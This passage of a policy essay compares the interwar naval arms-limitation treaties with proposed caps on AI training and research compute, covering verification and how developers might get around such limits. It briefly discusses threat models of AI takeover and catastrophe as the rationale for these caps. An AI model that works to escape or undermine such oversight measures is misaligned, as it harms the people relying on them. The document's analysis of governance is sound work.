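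Huntington expected treaties to redirect competition, and thought this could be useful. In his view, limits on numbers would push rivals to compete on quality and so make war less likely, while a ban on new weapons would push them to compete on numbers and make war more likely.

The years between the wars seem to fit Huntington's theory. The treaties limited battleship numbers, and for more than a decade the naval powers did not fight each other. After the limits ended, the United States and Japan raced to build more ships and went to war. Huntington suggests that Japan attacked in 1941 partly to act before the new American programme ended Japan's superiority in the western Pacific. He expected the losing side in a quantitative race to behave this way.

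But the case is weaker than it looks, because the treaties also restricted quality through the limits on each ship. The Anglo-American cruiser dispute was also largely about numbers, such as the seventy cruisers Britain wanted and the twenty-five large ones America wanted. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editors classed the Anglo-American rivalry of 1922 to 1930, which ended in a treaty, as quantitative.

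The Type 93 torpedo is another difficulty, because the United States did not match it before the war or even believe in it, so Japan's lead lasted for years. Japan's pursuit of quality also did little to calm relations, since its purpose was to let a smaller fleet beat a larger one. A government that expects to fight soon has good reason to buy more of the weapons it already has, so the race in numbers after 1936 may have been a result of the approaching war as much as a cause of it.

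Later research has not settled whether arms races cause wars. Susan Sample, in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, found that disputes were more likely to become wars when the countries involved had been building up their arms. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious.

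Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks instead whether a build-up is a country's best way to protect itself. If it is, it may be worth the risk, but otherwise it makes war unnecessarily likely. This test fits the Japanese case better than the contrast between quantity and quality. Japan's naval leaders recognised in 1921 that they could not win a building race with the United States. Their successors started one anyway and provoked an American programme that Japan could not match.

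### Why Japan left

The dispute inside the Japanese navy began at Washington. Tomosaburo Kato, who also led Japan's delegation, accepted 60 per cent of American battleship strength because he thought the gap would be wider without a treaty. Vice Admiral Kanji Kato, no relation, was furious and declared that war with America had begun. Tomosaburo Kato became prime minister and supported the pro-treaty officers, but he died in 1923. Kanji Kato then gathered the treaty's opponents around him. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) finds these opponents especially on the Naval General Staff, while the leaders of the Navy Ministry supported arms limitation.

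Kanji Kato, chief of the naval staff by 1930, insisted that Japan have 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers and opposed the compromise reached in London. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that rejecting it would start a race Japan could not win, and Stimson hinted that Britain and the United States might sign without Japan. Hamaguchi went to Emperor Hirohito, who told him to make every effort to conclude a treaty. Kato had to give way, and the news caused a fistfight within the Japanese delegation.

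Hamaguchi won, but his government had to promise the navy more money, and the dispute weakened civilian control over it. Six weeks after the treaty's final approval in Tokyo, an attacker shot Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds the following year. Over the next few years Kato and his allies drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

The army's invasion of Manchuria in September 1931 made compromise much harder. In February 1932 Secretary of State Stimson wrote that the naval limits depended on the other Washington agreements, including the promise to respect China's territory. Japan soon left the League of Nations. According to *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's publicity, the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the invasion, and from mid-1933 tried to regain it by campaigning in its own name.

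Japan now demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum fleet for itself, Britain and the United States. Britain and the United States refused because they had wider commitments than Japan, and equal totals would have left Japan much stronger in its own waters. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It repeated its demand in London a year later, and its delegates walked out after about six weeks of talks. Japanese diplomats and even some generals had warned that this would provoke an arms race. The *Los Angeles Times* welcomed the prospect.

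The cruiser rivalry between Britain and the United States did not cause this collapse. The two countries had settled it in 1930, and both wanted some form of limitation to continue. France and Italy never accepted the London totals, which worried Britain, but their refusal did not end the system either.

The cruiser dispute between Japan and the United States mattered more. It caused the crisis of 1930, and Andrade considers the London treaty a major factor in the Japanese militarists' victory over civilian government. Hall thinks the unequal ratios were a serious mistake because they humiliated Japan and isolated the politicians who wanted to work with the West.

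But Japan did not need more cruisers to be safe. Hall points out that under the London treaty Japan had more cruisers in service than the United States, and that the ban on new Pacific bases made Japan very hard to challenge near its own coast. This advantage was starting to shrink by 1934, because Roosevelt had begun building up to the treaty limits. A government content with Japan's position could have tried to keep the limits on American building, but one that wanted to expand in China had more reason to want a fleet strong enough to stop the United States from interfering.

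Cost had also become a weaker restraint. In the 1920s finance ministers expected cuts in arms spending to help the economy, but by the mid-1930s government spending seemed to be helping Japan recover from the depression. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's 1968 study concluded that naval treaties failed when a signatory put imperial ambition above economy, citing Japan as an example.

Japan's aims in Asia therefore seem to have been the main cause. Kanji Kato had opposed the ratios since 1921, but civilian governments overruled his side in 1922 and again in 1930. Even without the invasion of Manchuria, his followers would probably have demanded equality in 1935, but they would have found it much harder to persuade a government in Tokyo to abandon the treaties over it.

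## What an AI compute cap would limit and what it would leave free

Governments can count compute, as they can tonnage, and an AI system's abilities largely depend on it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit those abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before the system is trained. A developer knows in advance roughly how much compute a training run will take.

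Developers train an AI model by using chips to process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine the model's answers. They count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplications. The model learns general patterns during pre-training, the long first phase. Post-training then improves particular abilities, such as solving problems step by step. Running the finished model to get answers, called inference, also uses compute but doesn't change the parameters.

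### Three kinds of cap

A ceiling on each training run resembles the 10,000-ton limit on each cruiser. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. The parties would review the ceiling at least once a year and lower it as algorithms improved. The draft does not limit how many models a developer can train, so a company could train a hundred just under the ceiling, much as the Washington treaty let a navy build as many treaty cruisers as it could pay for.

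A limit on the chips a country or company has would resemble the tonnage totals for battleships. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes quotas on the production of advanced chips alongside ceilings on training runs. A shortage of chips would hold back training, research and inference together. But the owner could still divide the chips among these as it liked, as the Americans at Geneva wanted to do with their cruiser tonnage.

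A cap on one use of compute, such as AI research, is closer to the separate limits that the 1930 London treaty set on heavy cruisers, light cruisers and destroyers. Some proposals express this cap as a percentage of a company's compute, and the treaty also limited large destroyers by percentage.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends combining a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research and development, a progressive tax below that cap, and a ceiling on each training run as a backstop against evasion.

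### A ceiling on training and a ban on some research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, is meant to stop that from happening for as long as necessary, possibly decades. It sorts training by size:

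| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling that Scher and colleagues proposed was already below the frontier at the time. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels, because its displacement limits made navies scrap dozens of capital ships. The comparison isn't quite right, because navies scrapped those ships to meet the limits on total displacement, while the limit on the size of each ship applied only to new construction.

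The draft agreement allows existing models, much as the Washington treaty let Britain keep the oversized *Hood*. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not get these back, so the draft sets a lower ceiling on post-training to limit how much developers may improve them. The Washington treaty similarly limited the rebuilding of old battleships. The ceiling applies to each run, however, so inspectors would have to watch for developers who split a large improvement across several runs.

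The agreement would also control chips, measuring their computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. Within 120 days, governments would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored group of chips could not easily exceed the main ceiling.

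Owners could keep using monitored chips to run existing models. The agreement doesn't fix a total number of chips, but its governing council could limit annual production to stop a country from building the capacity for a breakout.

The most unusual part is the restriction on research. It covers better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods of spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The naval treaties had no comparable restriction. An equivalent rule would have stopped engineers from studying welding, lighter engines or the oxygen torpedo.

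Scher and colleagues think such restrictions are normally a bad idea but are necessary here. They use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, people could eventually train dangerous systems on ordinary home computers, and it is unclear whether governments could monitor those computers.

### A cap on research compute

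*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a much narrower limit, under which AI companies would keep their chips but could use only a limited share of them to make AI more capable. Companies would regularly publish how they had used their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures.

The table shows their example of a company before and after such a change. The figures are rounded, and the first row leaves out a small amount of customer use that the company also trains on.

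| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development to improve AI | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Their headline estimate, a rough one, is that a tighter cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean the very fast progress that might follow once AI systems take over AI research. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They published the plan quickly and are not very confident in any of its details.

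A percentage cap also allows more compute for improving AI as a company buys more chips. The company in the example starts with 66 per cent of its compute going into better AI, if the customer use that feeds into training is counted. Under a 15 per cent cap, it could return to the same absolute amount once its total compute had grown 4.4 times. If the total doubled every year, that would take a little over two years. A fixed tonnage limit did not rise when a navy had more money.

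The cap also depends on what counts as improving AI. Larsen and Dean would include any work that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes AI safer. Companies would have an incentive to reclassify their projects, much as Britain planned to reclassify three heavy cruisers as light ones by changing their guns. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. They are less worried about projects that use little compute. That seems reasonable for a rule about compute, though such a project can still produce a valuable idea.

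Requiring companies to do more safety research would have a different effect from capping capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so the race does not slow. In Gan's model, a catastrophe still becomes less likely because the laboratory learns more about safety in the meantime.

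Other proposals limit which models a company may use in its research. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published Larsen and Dean's plan, suggests allowing only models that finished training at least about nine months earlier. In the later *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that a cap on research compute is about as good as such a delay or slightly better, and they would ideally use both.

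### Where developers could put their effort

The next table compares the two plans with a ceiling on pre-training runs and no other rules.

| Input | Ceiling on pre-training only | Draft agreement of 2025 | Cap on research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | free | much research restricted | free, but experiments count towards the cap |
| Data | free | larger runs may use only approved methods | producing and filtering data counts |
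| Post-training | free | up to 10²³ FLOP a run | counts |
| Compute for each answer | free | free for permitted models on monitored chips | free for customers, counts when used to improve AI |
| Better chips | free | research restricted | free, and they increase the allowance |

**Algorithms.** Algorithms are where a ceiling on training runs leaves developers the most room. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that even a ceiling below the compute developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because better algorithms and data would keep improving the models. Developers could also save up discoveries for later, much as Japan built tenders that could be converted into aircraft carriers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls such a stockpile a "software overhang" and warns of a sudden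 burst of progress when governments allow larger runs again.

A cap on research compute would make new algorithms harder to find, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In Larsen and Dean's example, a 15 per cent cap would cut research compute to 15/66, or 23 per cent, of its earlier level. With the same labour, software progress would fall to about 51 per cent of its earlier rate. To make up for the cap, the company would need about 3.4 times as much research labour. These figures rest on one simple equation, and the real effect of so large a cut could be quite different. But if the equation is roughly right, labour and compute can only partly replace each other.

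AI systems now do some of this labour. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of researchers at the AI company Anthropic, though others at METR disagree. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, a company could not simply run thousands of extra AI researchers, because the compute they used would count towards the limit. It might instead rent another company's models for the work, which Lifland lists among the things auditors would have to look for.

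**Data.** A developer can get a better model from the same amount of training compute by removing poor material, choosing better examples or having an existing model write new ones. A count of training FLOP doesn't measure these improvements in the data. It also leaves out the compute used to write new examples unless the rules include it, as Larsen and Dean's cap does.

Companies with less compute may also learn from stronger rivals through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether distillation and talent can make up for the shortage of compute. Distillation would probably help less under a cap that everyone observed, because there would be no new, larger models to learn from. Companies could still distill the models that already existed.

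Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. If a treaty counted only pre-training, developers would have a reason to do more post-training. If it capped all training, they could still move compute between the two phases.

That shift would probably bring large gains at first and smaller ones later. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, was growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3 times in an older estimate. It predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. Developers could raise that share very quickly while it was small, but they cannot keep multiplying it within a fixed compute total.

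A cap on training compute would still let developers use more compute for each answer. A model often does better when it can work on a problem for longer, try several approaches and check the results. Developers could also give it better instructions and tools without changing its parameters. Larsen and Dean's plan would give companies more chips for running models, at least to serve customers. The think tank IFP proposes a similar shift if automated AI research becomes dangerous, moving compute and talent into inference and new applications.

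These plans therefore deliberately allow some substitution, on the assumption that answering customers' questions is safer than developing the next model. That assumption is less certain when the customer is using the model for AI research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no obvious sign that just running existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer, but they warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. If Kwa's estimate is even roughly right, uncontrolled inference is already a more serious gap in a training ceiling than it was when they drafted the agreement.

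Under a training ceiling, a faster chip lets a developer use the permitted FLOP sooner and more cheaply, but it does not raise the number permitted. Faster chips would matter much more under a limit on the number of chips, because a company could replace old chips with better ones, as navies replaced weak cruisers with stronger ones of the same tonnage. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids most of this problem, because a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

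Calculations per second are an incomplete measure. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that a system's capacity for training also depends on how fast chips can use their memory and exchange data with one another, but they keep FLOP as the main measure because it is simpler. Scher and colleagues add limits on memory and on the connections between groups of chips. The naval negotiators faced a similar choice and left out speed and armour.

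CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, forecast that if compute grew more slowly for economic and technical reasons, researchers would turn to better algorithms, better hardware and more specialised applications. It thought improvements in hardware and algorithms were unlikely to make up for the whole slowdown.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled.

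The best-known estimate, from Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the methods used to train language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year on average. Later estimates for recent progress are often a little higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families and estimates roughly 3.5 times a year. But a critic of the 2024 study argues that larger training runs and better methods arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and that the true gain may be about a tenth as large. That would average twofold a year over the same period.

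In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find out where the gains came from. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design, rather than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

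The study's findings, combined with improvements from other studies, could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. A 100-fold gain over eleven years would be about 1.5-fold a year.

They attribute much of the difference to the size of the training runs. Before 2017, the usual design for a language model was the LSTM, which processes words in order. The transformer, introduced that year, processes many words at once. In these experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, which took more compute. Extending the trend to the scale of training in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

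Developers also got better at dividing compute between making the model larger and training it on more data, which again mattered more in larger runs. At the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The change to the transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the better division of compute a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two make up 88 per cent of the total.

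A good part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may have come from using a few good algorithms in ever larger training runs. The training compute used for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 each year. If a treaty had stopped that growth, measured efficiency gains would probably have slowed too, even if researchers had kept having ideas at the same rate.

This evidence is limited because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. They also cover pre-training and leave out most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would still allow runs vastly larger than those in the experiments. Developers would keep most of the benefits of scale they already had and lose only the further gains from runs above the ceiling.

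### Three years under a fixed cap

Suppose a treaty sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and efficiency triples every year. After one year, a run at the ceiling achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began. After two years the figure is 9 × 10²⁴, and after three years it is 27 × 10²⁴. This figure is the run's effective compute, which is its actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since the treaty began.

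To keep capability constant, the treaty would have to lower the ceiling by the same factor each year, to a third of its original level after one year, a ninth after two and 1/27 after three, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. In general, if efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a fixed ceiling permits *g*ᵗ times the original effective compute after *t* years, so the ceiling has to fall to 1/*g*ᵗ of its original level to keep effective compute constant.

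The table repeats the calculation for the other rates. The last column shows how long a run at the lowered ceiling would take on 16 H100s, the largest group Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after three years | Ceiling needed to hold capability still | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 months |
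| 2 times | 8 times | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 months |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 3.5 times | 43 times | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP | 17 days |

A fixed ceiling on training compute would slow progress considerably, even if efficiency tripled every year. Without the ceiling, training compute would grow 4.1 times a year, and the two together would increase effective compute about twelvefold a year. Three years under the ceiling would therefore bring about as much growth as 16 months without it. If efficiency grew only 1.5 times a year, with or without the ceiling, three years under it would bring about as much growth as eight months without it.

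Efficiency may grow more slowly under a cap, because some gains come only with larger runs and because researchers might have less compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. Taken literally, this means that progress would stop if compute stopped growing. That is probably too strong for a cap on single training runs, because developers could still buy more chips and run more small experiments.

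Efficiency could also improve faster, because developers who can no longer make their training runs bigger have more reason to look for efficiency gains and could move researchers and chips to that work. AI systems may also do more of the research. Progress may come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone equalled about two years of ordinary progress, and the much larger figure from Gundlach and colleagues suggests this may be too low. Even if a treaty lowered its ceiling on a fixed timetable, one such discovery could leave the ceiling too high.

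## Where the comparison between warships and compute holds and fails

People who expect a compute cap merely to move AI competition elsewhere make the same three assumptions as critics of the naval treaties. They assume that rivals will still want to compete under the cap, that rivals will have other ways to do it, and that those ways will work about as well as more compute would have.

The motive is probably as strong for AI as it was for navies, although some competitors would like to slow down. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower development. Finke describes companies that want to slow down, or claim to, but expect the others to overtake them if they do. Governments were in much the same position in 1921, and the Washington treaty let them stop together.

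Developers could also compete in other ways, such as through better algorithms and data. How well these would work depends on which compute the cap covers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A cap on pre-training compute alone would not have restricted that improvement, but a cap on all training compute would have, because reinforcement learning uses compute too.

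### Measures that stand in for power

Tonnage and compute are both rough proxies for what governments worry about. A heavier cruiser was usually stronger, and a model trained with more compute is usually more capable, but designers can improve either without increasing the tonnage or compute that an agreement limits.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure closer to capability (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure is better. Developers would agree on a level and promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor AI systems well enough to meet a stated goal.

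This measure would need a common definition. Language models process text in tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which gives them a lower perplexity per token. A limit that ignored this difference would treat Anthropic's models as more advanced than they are. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it would not be hard. They are probably right, since navies also had different ways of stating a ship's weight before they agreed on standard displacement.

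Developers could also design models to fit the definition. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would do badly at predicting ordinary text, so it would look weaker than it was. Japan did something similar with the *Mogami*, which counted as a light cruiser because of its guns but had a hull suited to heavier ones.

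The measure also covers only part of training. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic expects a limit on pre-training to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. The naval treaties had a similar effect when they limited guns but not torpedoes.

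### Weighing a ship and classifying research

Research compute is harder to define for a cap than standard displacement was. An official could in principle put a cruiser into the agreed condition and work out its weight. Navies could argue about how much food and ammunition to include, but the result didn't depend on what they planned to do with the ship.

Whether compute counts as research compute depends on its purpose. Two jobs may run similar calculations on identical chips, yet only one may be meant to make AI more capable. The same experiment may also improve both safety and capability. Westover and Sheffield set three tests for a definition: restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the restriction should still do so if companies change or relabel their projects to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

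They note that counting everything an AI company does would pass all three tests. They prefer a narrower definition because it leaves companies free to use compute for safety research and serving customers, but accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy to measure perfectly. The 1922 treaty's ban on preparing merchant ships for conversion into warships also depended on what the work was for.

A ceiling on the FLOP in each training run is much closer to a limit on standard displacement, because an auditor can count calculations without judging what they are for. Companies could also get around it more easily by improving something it doesn't limit. Negotiators would have to choose between a simple measure that leaves out a lot and a broader one that companies could dispute.

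### Capacity kept ready

Developers could prepare for breakout under a compute cap by saving better algorithms, much as Japan prepared with its convertible tenders. A company that had moved most of its chips to serving customers could also move many of them back to research. It would lose revenue and might have to change how the chips are connected, but it would not need to manufacture anything. Japan took more than a year to re-arm the four Mogamis, partly because it was short of guns. A breakout in AI would probably be much faster, so other countries would have less time to respond.

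### Ships, files and copies

Tonnage is a property of a finished warship, while compute is an input to making an AI model. A cruiser's displacement could be measured years after its launch, so the British could discover the *Gorizia*'s true weight when it needed repairs. Inspectors may be able to estimate the compute used to train a model from its size and training data, but they would usually need records of the training itself. They therefore have to watch the chips during training or be able to trust the records afterwards.

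Software is also easy to copy. A navy that stole the plans of a better cruiser still had to find the steel, build the ship and count its tonnage against the treaty limit. A company that steals a finished model can run it without paying for the training, and one that steals an algorithm can use it in its next training run. A ceiling on training runs does not limit how many copies of a permitted model people use.

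Copying makes a limit on AI compute less secure, but it may also extend the slowdown to rivals. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Cruisers did not have this link. If the United States had built worse ones in the 1920s, Japan's would not have been worse as a result.

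This would not hold back a country that could make the next advance itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years. The naval powers had less to fear from outsiders, because few countries could build a battleship and the treaty barred the signatories from building oversized ones for anyone else.

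### Companies, research and automation

Naval architects could develop a better hull without using any of their navy's tonnage, but AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. A cap that covers experiments therefore limits one of the main substitutes for larger training runs, which is the best reason to think it would do more than redirect competition. That reasoning does not apply to a cap on only the largest runs, since researchers could still do as many small experiments as they could afford.

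The competitors are different too. Shipyards wanted orders, but they did not build battle fleets on their own initiative. AI companies decide for themselves which models to train, and they compete for customers and investors as well as for national advantage. A government that signed a compute agreement would have to control companies that had not negotiated it and might lose money because of it.

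The naval treaties saved governments money, and the United States and Britain were content for years to stay below some of their limits. A company that has already paid for its chips has much less reason to leave them idle. A cap on research compute reduces this problem because the company can still use the chips to serve customers, although it may worry that its products will fall behind.

AI systems can also help build their successors, which no cruiser could do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the public should be able to follow how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. If a cap leaves research by AI unrestricted, an early gain could speed up later ones. If the cap counts the compute used by AI systems doing research, adding more of them leaves less for experiments.

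Copying, commercial pressure and automated research make a compute cap easier to undermine than a tonnage limit. But research needs compute, which makes the cap harder to get around, provided it covers that research.

### Saving money, preventing danger and buying time

Whether substitution defeats a limit depends on what the limit is for. The naval powers wanted to make peace more secure and competition cheaper, and they did not need warships to stop improving for that. They could save money even while their designers produced better cruisers, as long as those cruisers cost less than the battleships would have.

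Scher and colleagues want to keep AI below a dangerous level. Slowing progress is not enough, because the agreement fails if better algorithms reach that level with less compute. They also admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they set their ceiling low and allow governments to change it.

A cap meant to delay a dangerous system has an easier task than one meant to prevent it. Suppose that such a system would need ten times the effective compute allowed when the cap begins, and that efficiency triples every year. With a fixed ceiling, developers would reach that level in about 25 months. Without the ceiling, if training compute also grew 4.1-fold a year, they would reach it in about 11 months. The ceiling would therefore delay the system by about 14 months, which is enough if the goal is to gain a year but not if it is to prevent the system altogether.

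If efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the same ceiling would delay the system by more than four years. These figures rest on the assumptions that the cap does not change how fast algorithms improve and that effective compute is a good guide to danger. Both assumptions are doubtful, but a limit that developers eventually get around can still cause a useful delay.

Delay helps only if the time is put to use, however, and Gan's model suggests that extra safety research, done early, could bring much of the benefit without any delay. Moving compute from customers to safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent under a lower starting risk. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

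This result is evidence against assuming that delay is valuable in itself. But in Gan's model, a regulator limits both the length of any delay and the loss of services to customers, so the result is weak evidence about a long halt. The result also depends on extra compute producing useful safety research. If researchers mainly need time to think, test and argue, a slower pace could matter more than it does in the model.

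### How governments could check a compute cap

The naval treaties relied on declarations and on whatever attachés happened to see. Proposals to limit AI include much more checking, partly because governments do not trust each other and partly because secret AI work could do more harm than secret shipbuilding.

Scher and colleagues think governments could verify a cap because advanced training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Governments would trace new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through company reports, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would move the chips they found into monitored sites. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether they were training a new model or running an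 old one.

A ban on research into better algorithms would be harder to enforce, since a small group can work on ideas with few chips. Scher and colleagues suggest methods such as interviews and whistleblower protection. These could discourage a large company from running a banned programme but seem less likely to find a few people working quietly.

For a cap on research compute, Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. For research jobs, the log would also identify the code and data. People and AI systems would then decide which jobs counted as capability research. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps thirty randomly chosen projects it had placed outside the cap. An independent auditor would check them.

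Larsen and Dean concede that this basic system would not withstand a company determined to cheat. Executives could lie, staff could hide work from them, and a company could rent compute elsewhere or misclassify its projects. They believe stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

If this means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, the error is large relative to a cap of 15 per cent. A company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, two fifths more than the cap allowed. The extra compute would speed up its software progress by less than two fifths, because research also depends on labour. Under the simple equation that relates software progress to labour and compute, progress would be about 16 per cent faster than at 15 per cent of compute, but still much slower than without a cap.

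Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs such an account of compute, even rules that do not mention compute. For instance, a company that promises not to use its newest model for research could break the promise on chips that nobody was monitoring.

Some of this checking could begin without a treaty. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can check. But auditing a willing company is much easier than inspecting a rival state, so success with the company would not prove that inspecting the state was possible.

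### The secrets that inspection exposes

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because assurance conflicts with secrecy. According to the summary of their argument in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a crisis or war.

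Daley gives the example of the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections mattered, but they also gave opportunities for spying. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

The objection is stronger for AI than it was for cruisers. Knowing a ship's length and draft did not help a rival much, but research logs might describe the methods that give a company its lead, and a rival could copy those quickly. Even publishing overall perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, a drawback Pachocki judged acceptable. Scher and colleagues also list the leaking of sensitive information among the risks of their agreement.

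Technology may reduce the conflict. Chips could use cryptography to prove they had done only permitted work without revealing the details. But Daley warns that better tools for analysing records could reveal more secrets as well as more violations. Governments might allow less access as they realised this.

The choice of cap affects how much an inspector needs to know. Counting chips reveals less than measuring training runs, which reveals less than reading research records to decide what each project was for. The caps that do most to prevent substitution may therefore be the hardest for rival governments to accept. An independent auditor could partly solve this by reading the records and giving the other side only the result, but both governments would have to trust the auditor.

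Daley also doubts that verification can help if one country expects a lasting advantage from winning the race. The leader would then have little reason to give its rival any warning. In 1921, by contrast, all three leading naval powers had reasons to want the race to stop.

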